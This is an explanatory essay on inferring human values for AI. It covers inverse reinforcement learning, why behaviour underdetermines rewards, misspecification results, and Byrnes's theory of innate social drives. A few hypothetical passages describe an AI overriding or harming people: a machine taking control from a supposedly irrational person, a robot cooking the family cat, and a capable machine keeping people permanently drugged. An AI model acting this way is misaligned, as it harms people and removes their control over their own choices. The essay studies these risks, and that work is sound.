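In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and learns by trial and error which behaviour scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the formal problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

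The person is in some state, such as a driver at a particular junction. She takes an action, such as turning left, which leads to a new state with some probability. Her policy, a complete description of her behaviour, gives the probability of each action in each state. The observer knows all of this and has to find the reward for each action in each state. Most versions also include a discount factor, *γ*, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step she waits for it.

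Economists study nearly the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but call it dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields and describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL in the real world. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this function improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

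Google needed only routes that travellers would like. If drivers avoid a road because it frightens them and the model attributes this to the scenery, the recommendation may be just as good. But a machine meant to act on someone's values in new situations has to get the reasons for that person's choices right.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even perfect information about someone's behaviour is compatible with many reward functions. A function that gives every outcome zero reward fits anything a driver does, because every choice is then optimal. Multiplying all her rewards by five doesn't change what she should do. And if she always takes a ten-minute route over a fifteen-minute one, we learn which she prefers but not how strongly.

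Choices give more information when the person occasionally lapses. Suppose the odds of choosing one route over another depend on the difference in reward between them, as in the softmax formula used to model the shock task. The difference is then about 1 for a driver who takes the faster route 73 per cent of the time, and about 3 for one who takes it 95 per cent of the time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an assumption like this lets us work out exactly how much ambiguity is left, and that observing the person in several environments can reduce it.

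But the randomness has more than one explanation. In IRL, researchers often treat it as noise in the person's decisions. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume the person chooses perfectly but knows things the observer doesn't. Both assumptions can lead to the same formula. If a driver takes the slow road one morning in ten, she may have made a mistake, or she may have had a parcel to drop off. A navigation system should correct her in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

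### Rewards and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides whatever produces a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

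Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function unless we assume something about the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. This is because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. More observation doesn't help, since the problem remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

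Consider a woman who refuses 8 units of money to give a stranger 5 electric shocks. In the earlier example with a weight on harm of 0.7, accepting was worth −1.1 to her and refusing was worth 0. Here are three explanations of her refusal, along with what a machine should do if it has to answer such offers for her and tries to maximise her reward:

| Planner | Reward for accepting | Reward for refusing | Her choice | The machine's choice |
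|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | −1.1 | 0 | Refuses | Refuse |
| Minimises reward | +1.1 | 0 | Refuses | Accept |
| Follows a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Refuses | Either |

Offering her other amounts does not rule out any of these explanations. Suppose she accepts 20 units for the same shocks. A maximiser's reward for accepting is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = +2.5, so a maximiser would accept. A minimiser's reward is −2.5, so a minimiser would accept too. The habit becomes a longer list of responses, which now includes "refuse 8, accept 20".

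Nobody seriously thinks that people try to get as little as possible of what they want, as in the second row, but a more ordinary explanation has the same practical consequence. Perhaps the woman wants the money and doesn't much care about the stranger, but loses her nerve whenever she has to press the button. A machine acting on this explanation would press the button for her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine trying to serve an irrational person's preferences has a reason to take control away from her, so it is important to know whether she really is irrational.

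Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one. If a machine knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Any such pair must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The fixed habit is that description with a reward of zero attached, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The minimiser is the maximiser with two minus signs added, so the two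 are about equally simple.

They argue that a sensible explanation must also specify where the person goes wrong, and by how much. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include thousands of such details.

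Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. If a person's brain applies a planner to something like a reward, the shortest description of her behaviour might do the same. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the fixed habit. But simplicity still wouldn't single it out, because the fixed habit and the version with two minus signs would be about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and conclude that this doesn't solve the problem either.

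### The planner is the missing integration

Much of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner is the integration that, as discussed in earlier sections, remains unexplained. Without knowing how the brain does this, we don't know which planner to assume, so the values we infer from a person's choices depend on a guess.

The guess matters even for ordinary, reasonable planners. One person in the earlier example refused 8 units for 5 shocks only because her loss aversion doubled the weight of any added shocks. Armstrong and Mindermann list loss aversion among the biases that make people depart from rationality. If it is a bias, it belongs to the planner, and a machine acting for her should remove it, value the offer at +1.5, and accept. But if she believes, as many moral philosophers do, that adding to someone's pain is worse than failing to relieve it, then the doubling is one of her values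 and the machine should refuse. Both interpretations use the same equation and fit her choices equally well.

Inferring values from choices can also go wrong when a person is following a rule. Suppose a man refuses 400 units of money to give a stranger 5 shocks because he never hurts people for money. A researcher who assumes that he weighs harm against profit will infer that each shock matters to him more than 80 units. A machine using that estimate would spend 80 units of his money to spare a stranger a single shock, although he has never shown any wish to do so. The researcher could discover this mistake by offering him the chance to pay to remove shocks, but would first have to suspect that he might be following a rule.

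The card game described earlier poses a similar problem. If a player lies for money but condemns others for lying, her choices don't show whether she values honesty.

### How much does a wrong planner matter?

All models of people are somewhat wrong, so the practical question is how much a small error in the planner affects the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this mathematically for the three planners that most IRL researchers assume:

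- **Optimality.** The person always chooses one of the best actions.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** She chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(*βQ*), where *Q* is the total future reward she can expect after that action and *β* sets how consistent she is.
- **Maximal causal entropy.** She balances reward against keeping her choices varied.

The assumption that a person chooses optimally tolerates no error about how she actually behaves. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about how she behaves and will still find out which actions are best for her, provided that she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. This condition allows for many kinds of carelessness, but not for fear or habit that usually leads her to choose the worse option. If the observer also wants to rank all the other ways she could behave, Boltzmann rationality tolerates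 only a wrong value of *β*.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, although in 2022 they had expected that it would give one. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they are exact opposites. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. Small errors about how actions lead to new states can have the same effect.

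For example, a reward function might give the driver 990 points for entering a town and take away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth 990 now, so the two cancel and the town has no effect on her behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.98, the loss is worth only 980, so she gains 10 points by visiting. If her other rewards are around 1 point, she will go out of her way to pass through the town. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes the town bonus, but the bonus greatly affects what she does if her true discount factor is 0.98.

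These worst cases depend on allowing such strange reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of them, if the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. In the shock task, researchers consider only money and shocks, and each choice has immediate consequences, so the discount factor hardly matters. Skalse and Abate's longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. This finding is more encouraging than the theorems, and it means psychologists and neuroscientists can help by improving the models.

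*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. A researcher may therefore get a clear answer with no sign that anything is wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises earlier attempts to model human errors for assuming that people's behaviour stays fixed. A participant who accepts the first few offers and refuses later ones may have changed her values, or she may have learned how much the shocks hurt.

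*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more favourable, finding that the error stays limited if the person is slightly mistaken about her objective, or is more or less erratic than the observer assumes. But this holds only if some reward function close to the true one would explain her behaviour under the assumed planner. Skalse and Abate had found that errors of this kind do little harm. The woman who slightly overestimates how much a shock hurts meets the condition, since she acts like someone who cares slightly more about pain. The man with a rule against hurting people for money may not meet it, because no single price for pain describes both his refusals and what he would pay to prevent a shock.

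### Could brain recordings break the tie?

Two people may behave identically while their brains do different things, so brain recordings might reveal values that can't be inferred from choices. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell which by reading the code to see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it.

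This works only if the number labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. Brain cells have no labels, so researchers have to work out what a cell represents, usually by comparing its activity with behaviour. *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry* reports recordings of single neurons in two monkeys choosing between lotteries. The neurons' combined signals matched the attitudes to risk estimated from the monkeys' choices, including the way the monkeys distorted probabilities. So the distortion is already present in the reward circuitry, but that doesn't establish whether it is a preference or a mistake. Recordings of loss aversion in a person would leave the same question open.

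Brain recordings can still help distinguish random variation in choices from changes in value. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, two monkeys moved a lever to bid against a computer for juice, using an allowance of water. A monkey that won paid the computer's price instead of its own, so it did best by bidding what the juice was worth to it. Dopamine neuron activity reflected the value the monkeys placed on the juice from trial to trial. This is evidence that some of the variation in their bids came from changes in how much they wanted the juice, not from careless lever movements. A model based only on choices might have treated all of that variation as noise.

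Perfect recordings could probably rule out a fixed habit as the reason the woman refuses to shock a stranger. If her brain calculates, some cells should track the money and others the shocks, and weakening the shock signal should make her more willing to accept. If she has only a stored list of responses, there should be no such calculation to disturb. Recordings combined with interventions could also show whether she weighs the shocks or follows a rule. The scans of people earning money from a stranger's pain were a small start on this work. They suggested that participants refused partly because the money seemed worth less.

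No brain recording could distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser in the table, because they may be two descriptions of the same cells. Someone who says the woman's brain maximises −1.1 and someone who says it minimises +1.1 would predict identical activity. To choose between them, we need an independent reason to count a signal as good for her. We could use the signal's role in learning, since animals repeat actions that are followed by activity in certain dopamine neurons. That would be a sensible way to choose the sign in most cases, but cocaine also drives this system, and many people who use it wish they didn't.

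At least one study, *NeuRL* (2022), has combined IRL with neural recordings. It first infers a subject's reward function from behaviour, then learns how the firing of neurons corresponds to it, and finally uses new recordings to predict behaviour. It predicted behaviour on individual trials much better than the methods it was compared with. However, because the first step relies on behaviour alone, any mistake about how the subject turns rewards into choices carries over into the interpretation of the neurons. To decide between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, researchers would need to be able to use the recordings to correct the reward function inferred from behaviour.

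*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) surveys eight ways that neuroscience could make AI safer, including inferring the brain's objectives from neural data and behaviour. It also notes that neuroscience is still short of data. The capacity to record electrical activity from neurons doubles about every five years. The survey describes many of its proposals as speculative.

### Do weak assumptions suffice?

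People routinely infer what others want without brain scans, and they often agree about it. Since Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to human observers too, they conclude that this agreement must depend on shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would be enough for a machine to make similar inferences.

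Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) studied this ability directly in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*. Participants in a scanner watched other people choose between slot machines that gave out foods with different probabilities, and had to learn which machine gave what. Some of the people they watched shared their tastes in food and others did not. Participants worked out the rewards behind the choices they saw rather than just copying them. To do this, they had to assume that someone who likes a food will try to get it, which rules out the minimiser.

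Researchers can check such inferences when they already know what a person is trying to do. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* describes a task that people and monkeys could perform with different strategies. The researchers used a computer model of two possible objectives to find which features of behaviour should distinguish them. When they told people which objective to use, they could identify it from these features. After this check, they applied the method to monkeys, which they could not instruct.

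So weak assumptions can be enough, at least when there are two known candidates and someone can check the answer. The Google Maps project had a similar advantage, because drivers nearly always want to arrive. Moral choices are harder to interpret. Assuming that people roughly pursue what they value rules out the minimiser, but it does not establish whether loss aversion is a value or a bias, or whether the player who lies for money really cares about honesty. People's shared assumptions may not settle these cases either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

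The machine could ask the woman whether she refused out of principle or lost her nerve. Formally, her answer is more behaviour, and the machine needs a separate planner to interpret it, since she may be mistaken or want to make a good impression. In practice, most people would trust her answer more than a guess. But in an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices between gambles were rational, then presented arguments for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. If the woman's opinion of her own refusal can shift in the same way, the machine's conclusions about her values will depend partly on how it asks the question.

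## Can a model of human values be built up from innate drives?

Inferring a person's values from her choices requires prior assumptions about what people are likely to want. Innate drives might supply some of those assumptions. An innate drive is a reaction or reward signal that genes largely specify, such as the unpleasantness of pain or the appeal of food to someone hungry. A machine that started with these drives could perhaps learn the rest of human values by watching people.

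Designers of such a machine would need to know what triggers each drive and what the drive makes rewarding. They could not learn either of these from knowing which brain region is active when people feel compassion.

### Mammalian values as a first guess

Sarma and Hay expect an AI to learn human values mainly by observing people, as in IRL, but it has to start with some guess about what those values are. They would base this guess on the emotions people share with other mammals. They use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's classification of these emotions into seven systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each system links a kind of behaviour to particular parts of the brain, mostly below the cortex. Care covers tenderness towards offspring and loved ones, and Sarma and Hay associate it with the hypothalamus and oxytocin. Grief covers the distress of a young animal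 separated from its caregivers, and drives animals to seek company.

Sarma and Hay illustrate the danger of a bad guess with a household robot that works out that the family cat is nutritious and cooks it. Suppose the robot thinks the family either loves the cat or is fattening it to eat, and each day it sees behaviour that is twice as likely if they love the cat. If the robot starts out 1 per cent sure that they love the cat, it needs 11 days to become 95 per cent sure. If it starts at 50 per cent, because mammals often form bonds of care, it needs only five. They argue that a machine that learns from fewer examples will do less harm while it is learning.

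The first guess matters even more when observation can't distinguish between two explanations. The woman who refuses to shock a stranger for money may care about him, or she may just lose her nerve. If both explanations fit all her choices equally well, a machine that starts by assigning a 90 per cent probability to her caring will still assign 90 per cent after years of observing her. Knowledge of human drives could therefore improve the first guess, but if that guess is wrong, observing her choices won't correct it.

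Sarma and Hay do not always distinguish between two ways of using the list. A machine could hold mammalian values as beliefs about people, and so expect them to love their children and resent threats. Or it could have the drives itself, which seems to be what they mean by "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". The difference matters for a drive like rage, because a machine that knows about rage might calm an angry person, but few people would want a powerful machine that could be enraged.

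The list also leaves out much of morality. It has no system for fairness, guilt or indignation, and it doesn't weight the systems it includes, so it does not predict what someone will do when care conflicts with fear. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) has a version that adds "human-specific elaborations" of the mammalian systems, such as family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift-giving. This version is closer to what people care about, but research on rodents is less informative about gift-giving than about fear.

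Sarma and Hay hope that many conflicts between cultures will turn out to be superficial. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, and a Thai restaurant would suit them both. But people can share their underlying values and still disagree. The two people who judged the nurse in the earlier example both cared about fairness and loyalty, but reached opposite verdicts because they weighted them differently.

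### Is the underlying psychology reliable?

Soon after proposing mammalian values, the researchers began to worry about the evidence for them. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron point out that findings in several sciences have often failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the work. They call for a systematic effort to identify and repeat the "linchpin" studies on which a whole body of knowledge about human values depends. A year later, they described reproducibility as a key obstacle and had set up an online project where people could suggest studies to check.

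Repeating experiments would not settle every dispute. Sarma and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that people largely construct their emotions through social inference. She suggests that the literature on innate emotions may rest on questionable interpretations of studies with limited generality. If she is right, even a reliable experiment on freezing in rats could be a poor guide to what people mean by fear.

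The care system shows how such a mistake could enter a machine's model of human values. In 2017 the system's link with oxytocin looked secure, but researchers later found that voles without the oxytocin receptor still form pair bonds. A designer who had built a model of attachment around that receptor would have needed to revise it. The broad version of the proposal, which assumes only that mammals form attachments, is safer because the finding doesn't contradict it, but it gives a machine less information.

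### Working out the brain's reward function

A reward function requires more than a list of emotions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes inferring the brain's reward functions and its loss functions, which measure the errors that learning reduces. It recommends combining inverse reinforcement learning, artificial neural networks trained on particular tasks, and comparisons across species.

Several methods could provide evidence about innate drives. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behaviour. Researchers can also train artificial networks on different tasks, such as recognising objects or predicting the next image, and check which network's activity is more like recordings from the brain. Comparing species can help show which drives are evolutionarily old. Anatomy provides another clue, because a reward signal must have some route to the cells that learn from it.

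None of these methods identifies a reward function uniquely. Networks with different objectives may develop similar activity, and IRL requires an assumption about how people turn rewards into choices. The proposal is most useful if the methods have different weaknesses. For example, if behaviour suggests that a stranger's pain is aversive, researchers could look for a corresponding signal that reaches the brain's learning systems and test whether blocking it stops people or animals from learning to avoid harm.

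### Learning and steering

The most detailed attempt to explain how innate drives could produce moral feelings is Steven Byrnes's. He published it online in 2024, and a revised preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* appeared in May 2026. He divides the brain into two parts:

- The **learning subsystem** includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning algorithms start from random settings and acquire their content during a person's life.
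- The **steering subsystem** includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains reactions that the genes specify, including the signals that make some outcomes rewarding and others unpleasant.

Hunger illustrates the division between the learning and steering subsystems. According to Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025), a group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food more rewarding, and reducing growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. These cells contain no information about refrigerators, so the learning subsystem has to learn what a refrigerator is and that opening one leads to food. The steering subsystem makes getting the food rewarding.

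Byrnes holds that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he compares the brain to MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If MuZero's reward were always zero, he says, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus, some of which orchestrate parenting and sociality and others aggression.

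The MuZero comparison shows that a learner of that kind needs some reward, but not that it needs a separate reward for each social desire. A child could learn to be kind because kindness brings food, safety and company. Byrnes therefore gives further reasons to think that some social drives are innate. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing else. Adults may be more pleased by a film star's admiration than by that of an obscure official who could do more for them. These are everyday observations, though, and people could also have learned to value fame because it often brings other benefits.

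### Attaching fixed reactions to learned concepts

A steering subsystem fixed at birth has to respond to concepts that the learning subsystem acquires later. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and recognising an insult, discussed earlier, is an example. Suppose his acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. Some pattern of activity in his cortex represents the insult, and that pattern has to trigger an innate reaction to being disliked.

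The genes cannot connect those cells to the reaction, because he learned about Rita, politics and sarcasm during his life, and the relevant cells differ from person to person. Learning does not explain the connection by itself either, because it needs a signal that indicates when the reaction was appropriate, and something would have to produce that signal without already understanding Rita's remark.

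Goslings may solve a simpler version of this problem. For a few hours, starting about 13 hours after hatching, a gosling will adopt a conspicuous object as its mother, usually the real one but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector recognises anything roughly like a mother and trains a learned detector on whatever the gosling is looking at. When the period ends, the training stops for good, and the gosling has a precise detector for its own mother, connected to the innate drive to follow her, although its genes didn't describe her in particular.

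### From a friend's injury to compassion

A person's distress is harder to detect than a boot. The online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes four ingredients that could connect distress to an innate drive. An example shows how they fit together. Tom is thinking about dinner when his friend Maya shuts her hand in a car door.

Innate detectors in Tom's brainstem respond to Maya's voice and face, much as other detectors respond to scuttling spiders. These detectors turn on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species). They respond only to simple patterns of shape, sound and movement, so they cannot identify Maya or represent what a car door does to fingers.

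Short-term predictors link such innate reactions to what Tom has learned. A predictor takes some of the learning subsystem's activity as input, estimates whether a particular reaction is due, and adjusts when the estimate is wrong. Maya's face and voice have set off Tom's detectors many times, so her name or a text message can now trigger the same signal when she is not there. Years of pleasant company have trained other predictors to class her as a friend.

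Controlling attention and learning ensures that the predictors learn the right things. If they learned from whatever was on Tom's mind when Maya cried out, he might come to feel alarmed by the thought of dinner. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces Tom's attention away from dinner and onto Maya, the source of the alarm. He proposes that it also adjusts the learning rate, which can fall to zero when attention is elsewhere.

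Information about Maya's pain reaches Tom's steering subsystem through a brief simulated feeling. Tom's cortex has learned models of his own bodily feelings, and signals from his body normally keep these models matched to how he feels. Byrnes suggests that when Tom notices another person, he stops attending to those signals for a fraction of a second. The models then settle on the feeling that best fits his other thoughts, which is pain because he is thinking about Maya's crushed fingers. A predictor that learned from Tom's own displeasure responds, and his steering subsystem receives this response together with the signal for another person. It treats the combination as a sign that the other person is suffering. Tom need not deliberately put himself in Maya's place, and he may not notice any of this.

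The predictor must not learn during that moment, because Tom himself is not in pain. Suppose its response to Maya's injury is 0.6, the correct value for Tom's own pain is 0, and each experience removes a fifth of the error. Its response would fall to 0.48 at the next such injury, then 0.38, and to about 0.06 after ten. Tom would learn, correctly, that other people's injuries do not hurt him, but he would lose the signal his compassion depends on. Byrnes avoids this by letting the predictor learn only while Tom attends to his own body.

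The steering subsystem then has to turn Maya's suffering into a motive. Byrnes's "compassion / spite circuit" does this with two further quantities, which a simple formula can combine:

reward = *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *p* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and *a* is arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. If Maya's pain makes *p* −0.8, her friendship with Tom makes *f* 0.5, and Tom's arousal is 2, his reward is −0.8. On this account, Tom's compassion consists of finding it unpleasant to think about her pain and being attracted to plans that would make her feel better, such as fetching ice.

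However, Tom could also end the unpleasantness by looking away. Byrnes acknowledges that people who share another's distress sometimes shut the sufferer out. The mice that groomed hurt cagemates raised the same problem, since they may have been relieving their own stress. This kind of compassion leads Tom to help only if he cannot easily stop thinking about Maya, or if something else, such as loyalty, keeps him there.

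### Which parts are secure?

Byrnes is open about how confident he is in each part of the theory, and about where in the brain he is only guessing.

| Part of the theory | Byrnes's confidence | Where he would look |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and steering subsystems | "Rock-solid" in his mind | Cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum; hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Innate detectors of people | The same | Superior colliculus (for vision) or a neighbouring area |
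| Short-term predictors | The same | Mostly the amygdala, lateral septum and nucleus accumbens |
| Control of attention and learning rate | Newer, but he feels "pretty good" about it | Cells that release acetylcholine or noradrenaline, probably |
| Brief readings of simulated feelings | The same, with a little less confidence | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex |
| Compassion / spite circuit | Speculative and "oversimplified at best" | Somewhere in the medial hypothalamus |

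These are one researcher's judgments, and even the top row is controversial. The parts he considers most secure also explain the least about compassion. A brain with innate detectors and predictors could learn to fear spiders, but according to the theory, it would also need the simulated feelings and the circuit to care about another person's pain.

The theory fits some of the evidence from rats, such as the ACC cells that respond to both an animal's own pain and another's, and the weak reactions of rats that had never been shocked. But the rats may simply have learned to associate squeaks with pain. Byrnes similarly suggests that rats might help each other because the sound of a happy squeak is rewarding in itself.

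### Experiments that could refute the theory

To find the brain's signal for another person, Byrnes proposes starting from a known detector, such as one for faces, and studying the cells it connects to. The theory predicts that some of these cells also respond to voices and touch, and when an animal expects a companion who has not yet arrived. If researchers checked all the candidates and found separate cells for each sense and none that combined them, the theory would lose the signal that the rest of it depends on.

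The brief lapse in attention to one's own body should be easier to test. Byrnes says it affects bodily feelings such as warmth and pain. An experimenter could apply faint warmth to people's skin just after showing them a face, a spider or a house, and ask whether they felt it. People should miss the warmth most often after a face. Spiders also grab attention, so an equal lapse after faces and spiders would suggest ordinary distraction. If people noticed the warmth just as often after faces as after houses, that would cast doubt on the account of simulated feelings, unless the lapse was too brief for the experiment to detect.

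A more surprising prediction of the circuit is that compassion for a friend and pleasure at an enemy's misfortune depend on the same signal of another's distress. Silencing the cells that carry this signal should weaken both. If it weakened only compassion, the two would need separate explanations. Mice and rats may not be suitable for the experiment, since Byrnes found no clear evidence that rodents go out of their way to make an enemy suffer, as opposed to simply attacking it.

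Byrnes also claims that innate social reactions can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. The steering subsystem has signals for pain and arousal but nothing that could represent a belief. This makes indignation hard to explain. People blame the man who tried to poison his colleague but used sugar by mistake, even though the colleague feels fine. Byrnes could say that they have learned to associate such plans with suffering, or that they expect others to disapprove of the man. Evidence that infants react to harmful intentions before they could have learned these associations would count against Byrnes. The helper experiment failed to replicate, so he does not face that problem for now.

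### The same circuit produces spite

In the formula, making Maya an enemy changes *f* from 0.5 to −0.5 and Tom's reward from her pain from −0.8 to +0.8, so he would enjoy seeing her hurt. A machine with a copy of this circuit would therefore also have a capacity for cruelty towards anyone it regarded as an enemy.

Designers need not copy every innate human drive. Byrnes has suggested fixing the friend setting so that it is always positive. He does not think a machine needs spite to oppose a bully, since sympathy for the victim is reason enough. But he also warns that if people read each other's feelings by using models of their own feelings, a machine that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. Designers might have to give it a weak version of the feeling, or find another way for it to recognise spite.

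Strangers pose a different problem. If *f* is 0.05 and everything else stays the same, a stranger's pain is worth only −0.08, a tenth of Maya's. Yet in the shock task, most people gave up more money to spare a stranger from shocks than to spare themselves. Either people treat strangers as friends by default, or their restraint comes from something outside this circuit, such as a rule against hurting people or a wish to avoid blame. A machine with only this circuit might be kind to the people it knew and nearly indifferent to everyone else.

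### People with these drives do great harm

Soldiers who have massacred civilians presumably had the ordinary human drives, and some were affectionate parents. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* raises the general objection that a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce human faults, such as waging war, favouring one's own group and being easy to manipulate. It recommends identifying particular beneficial properties and copying only those.

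This assumes that the good and bad parts are separate, which Byrnes's theory gives some reason to doubt. He argues that the circuit for compassion also makes people want admiration. When Zoe makes eye contact with Tom, his detectors respond strongly, and she is usually thinking about him at that moment. The pleasure he registers in her therefore tends to be about something he has done, and he learns to seek her approval. This would encourage him to be helpful and follow the rules in a decent community, but it could encourage him to be brutal in a unit where his comrades admire brutality.

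### The same drive in a different learner

Even on Byrnes's account, the same drive can lead to different values in different people. He imagines a woman who reacts weakly when she glimpses or overhears people, and strongly when someone looks her in the eye. The circuit behind the drive is mostly active when others are thinking about her, so she develops a strong wish for admiration and less compassion. Someone who finds eye contact overwhelming and avoids it might develop more compassion and a weaker wish for admiration. Byrnes offers this as a possible explanation of why many autistic people seem to care less about being admired, but he has not tested it.

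An AI would differ from Tom far more than Phoebe does. It might have no body, no childhood and no need for company. This is a particular problem for the theory, because Tom's predictor learned to recognise Maya's pain from his own. A machine that has never been hurt would have nothing to train such a predictor on. Designers could give the machine something like pain, or train it on labelled examples of human feelings, but labelling would replace the mechanism that the theory was meant to supply.

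Greater ability could also change the behavior a drive produces. Tom's wish for Maya to feel better leads him to fetch ice, because he can't do much more. Byrnes worries that a very capable machine with the same wish might keep people permanently drugged, since the circuit would reward it when people seem to feel pleasure. He hopes that a drive for approval would restrain the machine, because people would object, but he finds the combined effect of the two drives hard to predict.

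Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing a machine's early experiences carefully, as parents do for their children. This is sensible, but parents rely on children responding to experience roughly as they did. Until researchers know how drives and experience combine in people, they cannot tell which experiences a different kind of learner would need.

### How much of the cortex is innate?

The grounding problem arises only if the cortex starts without concepts. If it contained an innate concept of a person in pain, the genes could connect that concept to compassion directly. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes takes the view that the cortex starts without concepts. He expects researchers such as Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins to agree, and most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, to disagree. Others compare the cortex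 to an artificial network that evolution has already trained. Byrnes concedes that the difficulty of the grounding problem could be a reason to reject his view, though he does not think it is.

Experiments on face perception partly support both sides. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-responsive patches in the cortex, which suggests that those patches depend on experience. But the monkeys also showed no preference for looking at faces, whereas Byrnes's theory needs an innate detector that would draw their attention to them. Yoichi Sugita, however, found in 2008 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did prefer to look at them. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that the usual face region in people blind from birth responds when they feel model faces with their hands. Something other than visual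 experience must therefore help determine where the region forms, though this need not be an innate idea of a face.

The answer affects how much of the brain the designers of a machine would need to copy. If Byrnes is right, the innate part of human values is mostly in a few small brain regions, and designers could combine a version of it with a general learning algorithm. If the cortex also contains innate concepts, the right reward function would not be enough, because an ordinary learning algorithm might never form the concepts that human drives depend on.

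### How far anyone has built it

Sarma and colleagues recommend simulating simple animals and eventually testing ideas about values in the simulations. One project they describe, OpenWorm, is an attempt to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. This is still far from simulating anything like care or grief. Their proposals for mammalian values do not include a reward function that a programmer could use.

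Byrnes wants to describe human social drives in something close to computer code and explain how nerve cells carry it out. So far he has published mainly explanations and diagrams. He writes that no one knows what reward function would keep a brain-like AI from being indifferent to people, and he calls for a field of research devoted to the question. No working system appears to combine his four ingredients.

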